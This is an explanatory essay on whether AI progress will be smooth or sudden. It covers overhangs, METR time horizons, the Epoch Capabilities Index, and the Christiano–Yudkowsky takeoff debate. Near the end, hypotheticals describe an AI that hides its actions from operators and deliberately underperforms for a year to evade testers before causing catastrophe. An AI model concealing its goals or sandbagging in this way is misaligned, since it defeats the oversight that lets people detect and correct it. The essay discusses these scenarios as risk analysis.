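# Is AI progress smooth or does it jump? Competition, overhangs and time to test alignment

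## What counts as a jump, and what an overhang is

AI systems have grown more capable year after year, but the people who study them disagree about whether progress will be smooth. Some expect capability (what a system can do when someone uses it well) to keep following trends that an attentive observer can extend into the future. Others expect at least one sudden jump to a system far above the earlier trend. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for expecting a jump. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a well-known case for smooth progress in 2018.

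Whether AI progress jumps may depend partly on competition. Rival companies may adopt every improvement as soon as it becomes possible, which would leave little to cause a jump. Or unused potential, usually called an "overhang", may build up in idle chips or in abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of a model, until something puts it to use.

### Speed and continuity

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which systems go from roughly human level to far beyond it. How fast a takeoff is and whether it is continuous are separate questions. Something that doubles every year, then every month, then every week becomes enormous very quickly, but its growth is still continuous because it follows a curve throughout. A field can also progress slowly for decades with a single jump in the middle, which makes it slow and discontinuous. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety,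 suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise.

People often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, as *Takeoff* notes, so "slow takeoff" has come to mean a continuous one, however fast it is. Christiano's "slow" takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, which would be one to ten years if the Industrial Revolution took about a century. Both camps largely agree that progress will be extremely fast once AI is better than people at AI research. They disagree about whether, before that, the world lives for a while with AI that is merely very powerful, and sees its effects and problems, or goes more or less directly from modest systems to overwhelming ones.

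A trend can also bend without jumping. Some authors count a sudden bend as a discontinuity too, but a bend shows only after several new data points, while one can be enough to reveal a jump. Because companies release models on particular days, all AI progress looks like a series of steps if examined closely enough. The useful test is whether a step lands far above the earlier trend.

### How big is a jump?

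*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured jumps in a survey of past technologies. The group calculates how many years of progress a new record represents at the rate up to the last record, then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and then goes from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" from ten years and "large" from a hundred.

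The same sum works for AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Now imagine that the record stands at 12 hours and that a model released two months later reaches 48. That is two doublings, or 14 months of trend progress, in two months, and the jump is 12 months. In general, if $T$ is the doubling time, $x_0$ the old record, $x_1$ the new one and $\Delta t$ the time between them,

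$$\text{jump} = T \log_2\left(\frac{x_1}{x_0}\right) - \Delta t.$$

The answer depends heavily on the trend drawn through the earlier points. The new record is the same throughout the table, a rise from 12 hours to 48 in two months, and only the assumed trend changes. METR found the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 on its newer set of tasks. The straight lines run through points on the seven-month trend.

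| Assumed trend before the new record | Trend progress in the new record | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| Doubling every 89 days | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| Straight line through the last 7 months (6 to 12 hours) | 42 months | 40 months |
| Straight line through the last 28 months (45 minutes to 12 hours) | about 90 months | about 88 months |

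A linear scale also shows jumps where nothing unusual has happened. If the record had doubled on schedule, from 12 to 24 hours in seven months, someone extrapolating linearly from the previous seven months would count 14 months of progress, and so a seven-month jump. Gregory Lewis (2026) gives a real example in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. That one version update was a bigger advance on a linear scale than all progress up to Opus 4.5, but on a logarithmic scale it was about 1.3 doublings.

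The data can justify a choice of scale, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date). The exponential is therefore the sensible baseline for time horizons, and most of the "jump" in the last two rows of the table comes from using the wrong baseline. AI Impacts also leans towards exponentials in ambiguous cases, but leaves the decision to the researcher.

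Two features of the method matter when it is applied to AI. First, its thresholds suit technologies that progressed slowly. At a seven-month doubling time, a ten-year discontinuity would mean about 17 doublings at once, a factor of roughly 145,000, which would take a 12-hour horizon to about 870 years of full-time work. A jump of a year or two would fall far short of that but could still matter a great deal. Second, the method subtracts elapsed time. If progress stops for a century and then all the missing progress arrives at once, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity, because the new record has only returned to the old trend. A burst of catching up after a pause in AI development would therefore not count as a discontinuity, even though it would feel abrupt to anyone living through it.

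### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the ECI

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They put together 170 tasks, which METR has since expanded to 228, and had both skilled people and AI agents attempt them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or an expert's estimate where METR has no good measurement. For each AI they then fitted a logistic curve, in which the probability of success $p$ falls as the task length $t$ grows:

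$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

The horizon is the length $t$ at which $p$ is one half, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit does not use release dates. METR therefore found the exponential growth over time in the data and did not build it into the model.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, so the horizon doesn't cover everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

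Jumps in this series are hard to identify, partly because the same proportional increase in task length can reflect a large or a small improvement in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AIs with a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, and a small improvement can look like a jump when it carries a model through the 2-to-30-minute range.

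Noise also makes jumps hard to identify. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons of individual models were much less stable, and a claim about a jump usually rests on one or two models. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, a gap equal to more than eight months of progress at a seven-month doubling time.

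The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, covers more ground. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale stitched together from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, so that one can compare models across periods longer than the useful life of any one test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$, and estimates all of them together from the scores:

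$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model should score 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The index's scale is a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, presents detecting a rapid acceleration as one of the index's uses.

A leap on one benchmark is weak evidence of a leap in capability, because the size of the leap also depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares two tests of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML rises from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a much steeper slope, the same improvement raises it from 25% to 72%.

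The ECI rises in a nearly straight line, which looks like steady improvement, while time horizons curve sharply upward, which looks like an explosion. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes, since the ECI tracks the logarithm of the time horizon fairly closely. Lewis also argues that both scales can rank models, but that a unit doesn't represent the same amount of capability at every point on either scale, and that the distances between models depend largely on modelling assumptions. This seems right about small differences, and it is a reason to be cautious about claiming a jump of a few months. A jump worth several years of progress would probably show up on any scale in use.

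### Four kinds of overhang

An overhang is progress that existing inputs already allow but nobody has yet made. In discussions of AI, the term was first applied to hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time someone develops the software. Once there is one such system, there can quickly be a great many. If the software is developed earlier, while the hardware is still expensive, powerful systems are rare at first.

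The same idea applies to training. If a government bans large training runs for three years while factories keep making chips, developers could start a far bigger run than any before it when the ban ends. Both situations are called a "hardware overhang" because more chips exist, or could be bought, than AI development is using.

An elicitation gap is the difference between how well a trained model performs and how well it would perform with better prompting, tools or further training. Closing such a gap raises capability without anyone training a new model from scratch. METR found a small one when it moved its tests from one software framework to another. On the original tasks, the same model, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated horizon of 94 minutes in the old framework and 78 in the new one. On the enlarged set of tasks, the two frameworks gave almost equal results.

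The use gap is the difference between what models can do and what people use them for. A law firm has a wide use gap if its staff only ask a chatbot to correct their spelling when it could also draft their contracts. If the firm closes this gap, its work may change abruptly, but the frontier, the best capability any system has reached, does not change.

Lastly, a release gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one. If a company finishes a model in March and tests it for six months, the public frontier advances in September, though the company's staff saw the improvement in March. Several such models released together would look like a burst of progress even if the research had advanced steadily. METR's published series covers only public models, so readers can't use it to distinguish a burst of releases from a burst of research progress.

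The phrase "capability overhang" is especially confusing because it has two meanings. Safety researchers generally use it for the elicitation gap, the abilities a model has that nobody has drawn out yet. OpenAI uses it for the use gap. A reader who confuses the two could mistake slow adoption by businesses for a sign that AI capability is about to rise suddenly.

### Why the shape matters

Whether AI progress is smooth or jumps matters most directly to forecasters. If capability stays on trend, they can extrapolate to estimate when a given ability will arrive, to within months or a few years, but they can't predict decisive abilities this way if those come in jumps.

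One objection to governments pausing AI development is that hardware would pile up during the pause and progress would come in a rush afterwards. *Takeoff* gives the usual reply, that manufacturers will make fewer chips if data centres stop buying them, and adds that a pause gives safety research time to advance.

Whether AI progress is smooth or jumps matters most for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Much of this work is trial and error. For example, when users find a way to talk a chatbot out of its safeguards, the developer patches the weakness in the next version. *Takeoff* argues that if progress is continuous, researchers can test safety measures on weaker systems and be more confident that the measures will work on stronger ones. After a large jump, the first real test of a method would be on a system that may already be too powerful to correct. But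 continuous progress doesn't guarantee much time for testing, because if it is fast enough, only weeks might separate the model on which researchers test a method from the model they are worried about.

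## The case that competition keeps progress smooth

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) made the best-known argument for smooth progress. He argued that working out how to build a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than working out how to build the thing itself. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. For the same reason, somebody will have built a still weaker version before that.

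### From a weaker version to a smooth curve

Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, then, someone will probably build one that is a little less intelligent. Christiano expected this weaker system to transform the world too, adding almost as much to economic growth and military power as the stronger one would. It would be so valuable that nobody would leave it unbuilt for long. Growth would therefore pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%, and the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already made very strange.

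The argument depends on investors funding weaker AI systems before stronger ones can be built. Suppose a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasons, in a passage Yudkowsky answers in the transcript of their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world". If that weaker system earned $20 billion a year, it would bring in twice its $5 billion cost before the stronger one appeared. An investor who waited for the stronger system would lose those profits to a less patient rival. Christiano applies the same reasoning to war: anyone who could build an AI that gave them a decisive advantage could have spent less on an earlier system that still gave them a large one.

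In the debate he used a similar argument against the idea of an AI that improves itself to overwhelming power in a day. He said that years before such a system existed, another could do the same in a month, and that earlier system would be the one to take off.

In a follow-up discussion the next week, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky narrowed the disagreement to whether advanced AI will resemble an innovation or an industry. The first aeroplane was an innovation. Few people were working on flight, so a small team could surprise everyone, but aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they mattered much. By the time a technology matters to the world economy, many well-funded firms are usually improving it and big surprises have become rare. Christiano thought deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was already an industry, and expected AI to develop much as computers, cars and solar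 panels had. Yudkowsky expected something closer to the first flight or the first nuclear weapon.

### World output as a test

Christiano defined "slow takeoff" as a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. If growth reaches 100% without first averaging about 19% a year for four years, the prediction fails and the takeoff counts as fast.

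Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave almost the same odds, with a 69% chance that Christiano's prediction would come true. Christiano gave a 10% to 20% chance to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes.

History mostly follows the pattern. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having doubled earlier over a period four times as long. It found them only between about 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, when any estimate of output is very rough. The Industrial Revolution did not break the pattern, and Alexander remarks that a graph of British output shows a smooth exponential through it.

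World output is a flawed test of whether AI capability jumps, though. The essay *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before it transforms it. Suppose AI's output starts at 1% of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI's share reaches about a third. In the four years before that, the economy has grown by only 67%, so it fails the test, even though AI's output grew at a constant rate. If AI's output triples every year instead, the economy passes. The test result therefore depends on how fast AI's output grows as well as whether AI capability jumps.

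Yudkowsky objected instead that regulation would keep AI out of most of the economy. He expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. In the debate, Christiano also offered a measure that depends less on regulators. He expected AI's output in any given field to become comparable with people's at some point, and proposed measuring how long AI then takes to become twice as useful. He guessed this would take about a year, whereas in a very fast takeoff it would take weeks.

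### A toy model of investment

A small model shows why competition would produce a smooth curve, and when it would not. Let $x$ be capability, counted in equal steps. Each step is harder than the one before, but any given step gets cheaper over time as chips and methods improve, so the next step costs

$$C = c\,e^{kx-gt},$$

where $k$ is how quickly the steps get harder and $g$ is how quickly costs fall. The step is worth $V = v\,e^{ht}$ to the firm that takes it, and this value grows at rate $h$ as the market for AI grows. Firms go on taking steps while $C$ is less than $V$ and stop when the two are equal. Solving for $x$ gives the frontier at time $t$:

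$$x^*(t) = \frac{\ln(v/c) + (g+h)\,t}{k}.$$

Under competition, progress follows a straight line because firms have already taken every step that was worth more than it cost, and new steps become worth taking only as costs fall and the market grows. Christiano described similar expectations in the debate. He is surprised when research produces something worth far more than was spent on it, although a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked for its success.

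Now suppose that the ratio of value to cost suddenly rises by a factor $m$, perhaps because someone finds a much cheaper method. Firms at once take all the steps that have become worthwhile. Measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the jump is

$$\text{jump} = \frac{\ln m}{g+h}.$$

If costs halve every year and the value of a step doubles every year, a tenfold improvement produces a jump of 1.7 years. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts would call substantial, would need an improvement of about a millionfold. In a slower field, where the ratio of value to cost improves by only 7% a year, a doubling is enough for a ten-year jump. Large jumps are harder to make in fast-moving fields, at least when measured in years, because the ordinary rate of progress is already high.

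### When competition would not prevent a jump

In the model, every step earns back its cost, costs and budgets change gradually, rivals can see the next step, and somebody wants the capability. If one of these assumptions fails, capability can jump despite competition.

If ten successive improvements are worth nothing and the eleventh is worth a fortune, no firm will pay for the first one alone. Firms will wait until all eleven together cost less than the eleventh is worth, then make them all at once. Yudkowsky thinks such thresholds are common. He considers a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations on the road almost worthless economically. Regulation can also create a threshold. He argues that a digital currency slightly better than its predecessors would have run into the same laws that stopped them, so the first to succeed had to be as different from them as Bitcoin was.

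Christiano replied that developers try to make early versions useful. He thought the timing of the first version was what mattered, and he expected developers to build it before it would be a very big deal. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which was new in 2021. He called it still almost useless, but predicted that such tools would quickly come to earn somewhere below $10 million a year and then double that every year. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if Codex either stagnated for five years or improved massively within two.

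A sudden fall in cost could come from a new method. AI projects often fail until someone supplies a missing trick, and then start working almost immediately. Christiano accepted that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not to the leading ones, which have already made the easy improvements. A rival method that improves faster could still overtake the established one. Whether progress then jumps depends on whether people adopt the new method while it is still slightly worse or only once it is far better. Christiano bet that they would adopt it early, in which case progress speeds up after the new method overtakes the old one but does not jump.

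Secrecy is harder to fit into the model. A company may hide a discovery or be the only one to have noticed a promising direction. Yudkowsky borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for things that people could know but few do, and thinks the history of technology is full of them. He argues that rivals may have spent heavily on AI research but little on the line of work that turns out to matter, so one group could spend $1 billion on that line before anyone else had spent $100 million. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, many companies were investing in better software, but no comparable team was trying to build a system like it.

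He also doubts that investors are as alert as Christiano's argument requires. Share prices around Evergrande, a troubled Chinese firm, swung sharply several weeks after he first read about its problems, even though financial markets have far more participants than AI does. But a delay of a few weeks would hardly show on a curve measured in years. The Covid-19 vaccines are a better example for him, because demand for fast vaccines in a pandemic was easy to foresee, yet nobody had factories ready to make them. Firms can leave a large, predictable gain unclaimed for a long time if laws, habits or price controls stand in the way.

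Budgets can jump as well, and in the model a tenfold rise in what a field can spend has the same effect as a tenfold fall in costs. Go is the clearest case, and Christiano estimated the size of the jump (Christiano and colleagues). Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, which put it 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Some of the lead came from extra hardware, and the rating method probably exaggerated it, but Christiano still put it at about ten years, up from five or six in his first estimate. That is just about enough to count as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

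Christiano attributed this to money, since individual programmers had been setting the records in Go until DeepMind, a large company's research team, took over. He did not expect the same to happen with the AI that matters most, because many firms would already be spending heavily on it. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computer hardware, and he expected the total to reach trillions. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from spending $100 billion on research in its whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a very fast takeoff likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to.

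### Competition smooths what people pay for

The last assumption, that somebody wants the capability, matters most because Christiano's argument relies on it. Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a jump is the short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring enormous gains in both. Companies, however, will be trying to make AI useful. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap from almost nothing to millions once it sets one up, but a company seeking profit would not have waited that long.

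Competition therefore smooths progress only on the things people are trying to improve. Christiano wrote in 2018 that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". Yudkowsky argues that even if some measure of AI rises steadily, nobody knows how it relates to the abilities that matter. Alexander illustrates this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Suppose perplexity falls steadily from 100 by one point a year, and AI is still useless at 80 but can take over the world a year later, at 79.

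Christiano called this "totally bogus". He said that if perplexity is the wrong measure, Yudkowsky should choose another, such as the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it or its scores on existing benchmarks, and Christiano would predict gradual progress there too. This answer is good for abilities that customers buy but weaker for those that worry safety researchers most, such as hiding plans from the people in charge, since no customer is paying for those and no company has a reason to improve them step by step. Christiano can reply that they draw on the same general skills as the work customers pay for. In the debate he doubted that any technique could help with general problem-solving without also helping existing uses of AI, "since it's all the same stuff". If so, dangerous abilities should grow along with useful ones, but how closely depends on how AI works, which can't be settled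 by economics.

### How close the leading developers are

If every developer can see which steps are profitable, none should get far ahead of the rest. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the most capable models.

A gap that short is evidence against one company pulling far ahead of everyone else, but it is weaker evidence that the frontier itself moves smoothly. The gap would be just as small if one developer made a leap and the others copied it within months. Followers can learn directly from leaders through "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This helps them catch up after a leap, but it doesn't give any developer a reason to take smaller steps beforehand.

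A comparison of public models also leaves out any stronger models that companies have not released. When progress is fast, a developer only a few months ahead can have much more capable models. METR found that the time horizon of models since 2024 has doubled every 89 days. At that rate, a developer six months ahead would have about four times its rival's time horizon.

Competition can take years to erode a lead, as it has in AI chips. In 2021 Christiano estimated that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was selling them for about ten times what they cost to make. He thought the markup was so high because the market had been small until then, and he predicted that it would not last, but admitted that he had already been wrong to expect a stronger challenge from Google.

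Even a long run of close races and steady trends would not refute Yudkowsky. As Alexander observes, Christiano expects steady growth, and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so they expect much the same world until very late. Such a run would still be some evidence for Christiano's view, because he predicts it more firmly than Yudkowsky, whose view also allows many other outcomes.

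### Smooth progress and the risk of takeover

Christiano expected smooth progress but still worried about AI. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that the basic reason to fear misaligned AI was "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". People would be creating new competitors with goals of their own, and it would take deliberate effort to keep that from going badly, however gradually the competitors improved. He thought a fast takeoff mainly made it more useful to prepare in advance. Competition may add to the danger if closely matched companies feel unable to stop and fix a problem in their training.

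## The case that decisive abilities arrive suddenly

Yudkowsky accepts that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an overwhelming one, though he thinks the gap could be as short as an hour. In his debate with Christiano, published in 2021, he says that concluding the slightly worse AI must have nearly as much effect on the world is "a massively invalid reasoning step", because a system can contain 95% of its successor's technology and have far less than a tenth of its impact. He asks which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and grew to a tenth of Amazon's value.

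### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Humans and chimpanzees diverged about seven million years ago, too recently for evolution to have made more than modest changes to the brain's design. Natural selection then shaped early humans for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. With hardly any redesign, the resulting brains could also master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which selection had never favoured. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up many fields at once. If so, such changes are possible, and AI researchers may come across one.

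Christiano replies that natural selection was not favouring science or technology in chimpanzees, whereas companies will be selecting for usefulness all along. He adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even though whole groups gain enormously. On this account, selection for general intelligence began late and then made quick but continuous progress, so the human case is weak evidence about AI either way. Yudkowsky concedes that the curve should look "at least somewhat different" when people are aiming for generality. But he thinks Christiano has only found a reason to set aside an awkward example and has not shown that AI's curve will be smooth.

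Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, examined the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and thinks it depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, so natural selection passed over an easy gain. Ngo gave this a probability of 50%. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. He gave this 30%.

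Ngo's doubts about chimpanzees come from the way culture builds up. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes along a chain whose expected length is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At 90% accuracy the chain has about 10 links, at 95% it has 20, and at 99% it has 100. Steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture suddenly worthwhile, and its earlier absence would not mean that natural selection had failed to favour a useful trait. Ngo gave a 40% chance that other species lack culture mainly because it is of little use given their other abilities, and 45% that selection did not favour it. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills worth teaching could still rise gradually.

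His doubts about people are more relevant to AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them, and they may be overlooking something equally simple now. The details of a modern AI also come from a training process rather than a human designer. That process optimises for whatever target is easy to measure, and it can produce abilities that nobody aimed for. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar objection, that AI researchers optimise narrow stand-ins for intelligence because nobody knows how to measure intelligence itself.

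In the discussion below *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defended Christiano. He compared evolution to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. A graph of the physicist's algebra skill would show a sudden jump, but only because he had been studying something else until then. Shah argued that AIs will not spend ages studying something else, because people will judge them by how useful they are. Another commenter combined Ngo's two probabilities and concluded that Christiano's reply had an 85% chance of failing. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the dispute was so narrow that it left out most of the relevant considerations. He called Christiano's reply plausible but "far from fully convincing".

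Ngo later gave a more specific version of it in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Chimpanzees evolved without any accumulated culture to learn from, so selection could not favour the ability to learn from it. AIs train on human language from the start, so a later system can't make a large gain by starting to learn from culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution. This seems to me the best answer to the argument from chimpanzees, because it identifies what caused the leap and shows that AI has already used it.

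Yudkowsky would deny that culture explains most of humans' intellectual advantage over other animals. He thinks the brain's algorithms improved, while Christiano thinks the brain mainly grew. This matters because if intelligence comes from adding more of the same, more computing power should improve AI fairly predictably. In the follow-up discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky argues that dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than early humans, since a brain uses a smaller share of a large animal's energy. Elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as human ones. Neither became clever in the human way, so he infers that the human line had found algorithms that made extra neurons worth having. Christiano answers that elephants need much of their brain to run a large body, and that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever. Brains had been growing faster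 and faster in both primates and birds, so any threshold probably came long before humans.

Even if brain size was what mattered, the returns may have been uneven. Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. The human case is good evidence that a modest change can bring a vast gain, but much weaker evidence about how often that happens when thousands of people are looking for gains.

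### Chain reactions and other thresholds

Christiano wrote that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with an example from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Let $k$ be the average number of further splits that each split causes. One split then leads to

$$N_n = k^n$$

splits in the $n$th generation. If $k$ is 0.999, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. If $k$ is 1.001, it grows by the same factor. The builders of the first reactor, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, had a nearly critical pile an hour before they had a critical one, and the nearly critical pile was no use as a source of power.

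An AI's improvements to itself could behave the same way. If each improvement leads on average to slightly less than one more, the process dies out, but if it leads to slightly more than one, the process keeps growing. The AI's ability to improve itself could rise smoothly past this threshold while the result changed completely.

Alexander doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction works. Neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI keeps the discoveries it makes, so any AI that can go on making them will eventually become very capable. The important question is how long each discovery takes, and that time could shorten gradually.

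Christiano suggested asking how long any given AI would take to improve itself to overwhelming power without human help. He guessed that the answer might halve every year. At that rate, about 13 years would separate an AI that needs two years from one that needs two hours, and the slower one would have taken off long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky disagrees. He thinks GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, would never reach that point, however long it ran. Ajeya Cotra, a third participant in the discussion, described the disagreement as being about how long the first AI that could do this would need. Yudkowsky expects a much shorter time than Christiano does.

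This is a real difference, but the nuclear analogy can't settle it. Physicists could calculate the critical point of a pile from measured properties of uranium. Nobody has a comparable theory for predicting whether AI has a critical point, or how sharp it would be. Alexander puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky, because a long period of gradual progress is some reason to expect more gradual progress. Yudkowsky thinks that default is itself what's in dispute.

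Yudkowsky also expects thresholds in the world around the AI. Suppose a system has a goal that its operators would stop it from pursuing. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it will probably do nothing, because they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it can act. A small gain in ability then changes its behaviour completely, which is part of why he thinks alignment gets only one critical try.

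Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so its best plan is to lie low for a year and pretend to be less capable than it is. Observers would see progress slow down shortly before the disaster. The AI's capability grows smoothly in this story, but to observers it seems to jump. The story also requires the AI to fool its testers for a year, even though earlier and clumsier systems would presumably have tried the same thing and given themselves away. Yudkowsky expects people to misread those warnings, because operators who notice that a model avoids doing anything they would object to will mostly be pleased with it.

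### Missed investments and blocked products

Christiano's investment argument depends on people recognising profitable steps and being free to take them. Yudkowsky doubts both, citing slow markets and missing vaccine factories. He also expects the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on sale, because the gap between prototype and product is usually wide. He points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which was far better than specialists expected even after the first AlphaFold had shocked them. He credits the leap to DeepMind's unusual skill at combining many known ideas in one system.

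Yudkowsky grants that some industries advance through many small, well-funded improvements, and that AI could become one of them, but he objects that Christiano treats this as the default. Even in chip manufacturing, where rivals invest billions, first Intel and then TSMC held an advantage that the others could not match.

Christiano didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was fairly small. He relied on his view that a technology has usually become an industry before it has large effects, and he asked for a precedent. He argued that if a world-ending AI can appear suddenly, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too, and they don't seem to.

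Yudkowsky argues that, because of regulation, early AI systems could be very capable and still barely show up in economic statistics. By 2021 scientists could design a vaccine in a day, and nearly all the remaining delay came from getting permission to sell it. A flawless translation program would not open borders to foreign workers, and an AI that could build houses would face the same laws that already stop people from building them.

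Christiano and Cotra think Yudkowsky is looking at the wrong industries. Houses and hospitals are heavily regulated, but much of what AI needs for its own growth is out of the public's sight: chip design, data centres, factories, solar panels, mining equipment and shipping. Google was already using machine learning to share work among its AI chips, without needing a regulator's approval. Christiano predicted that computer hardware and software would make up 10% to 20% of the economy by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI were speeding up the whole chain of chip production, this would matter much more than the economic growth he usually dismisses.

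The objection about regulation seems right for national output but weak for AI itself, where companies can use a new model internally on the day they finish it. It also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test, because when no products leap from worthless to hugely valuable, he can say that regulation prevented it. That may be true, but it means the absence of such products doesn't count much against him.

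### A new method on existing hardware

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, and he expects a different kind of algorithm to replace them. The human brain shows that such an algorithm exists, and he thinks it must be fairly simple because its design has to fit in the genome. He sees the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one learning system repeated about 100 million times. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars studying the cortex without working out how it learns.

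Byrnes guesses that an AI using this algorithm could learn to think at a human level on roughly a single gaming graphics card. That would be a thousandth of the computing power companies used to train language models in 2022. In the investment model from the previous section, a thousandfold saving would produce a jump of about five years, even in a field where costs halve and the value of each step doubles every year. There would also be a hardware overhang, because the world would already own enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems.

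He also expects the last stage of research to be short. Once the new method is clearly on the way to general intelligence, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He thinks the step would take at most two years, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might be enough. His estimate does not depend on AI improving itself, though he thinks that would shorten the period further.

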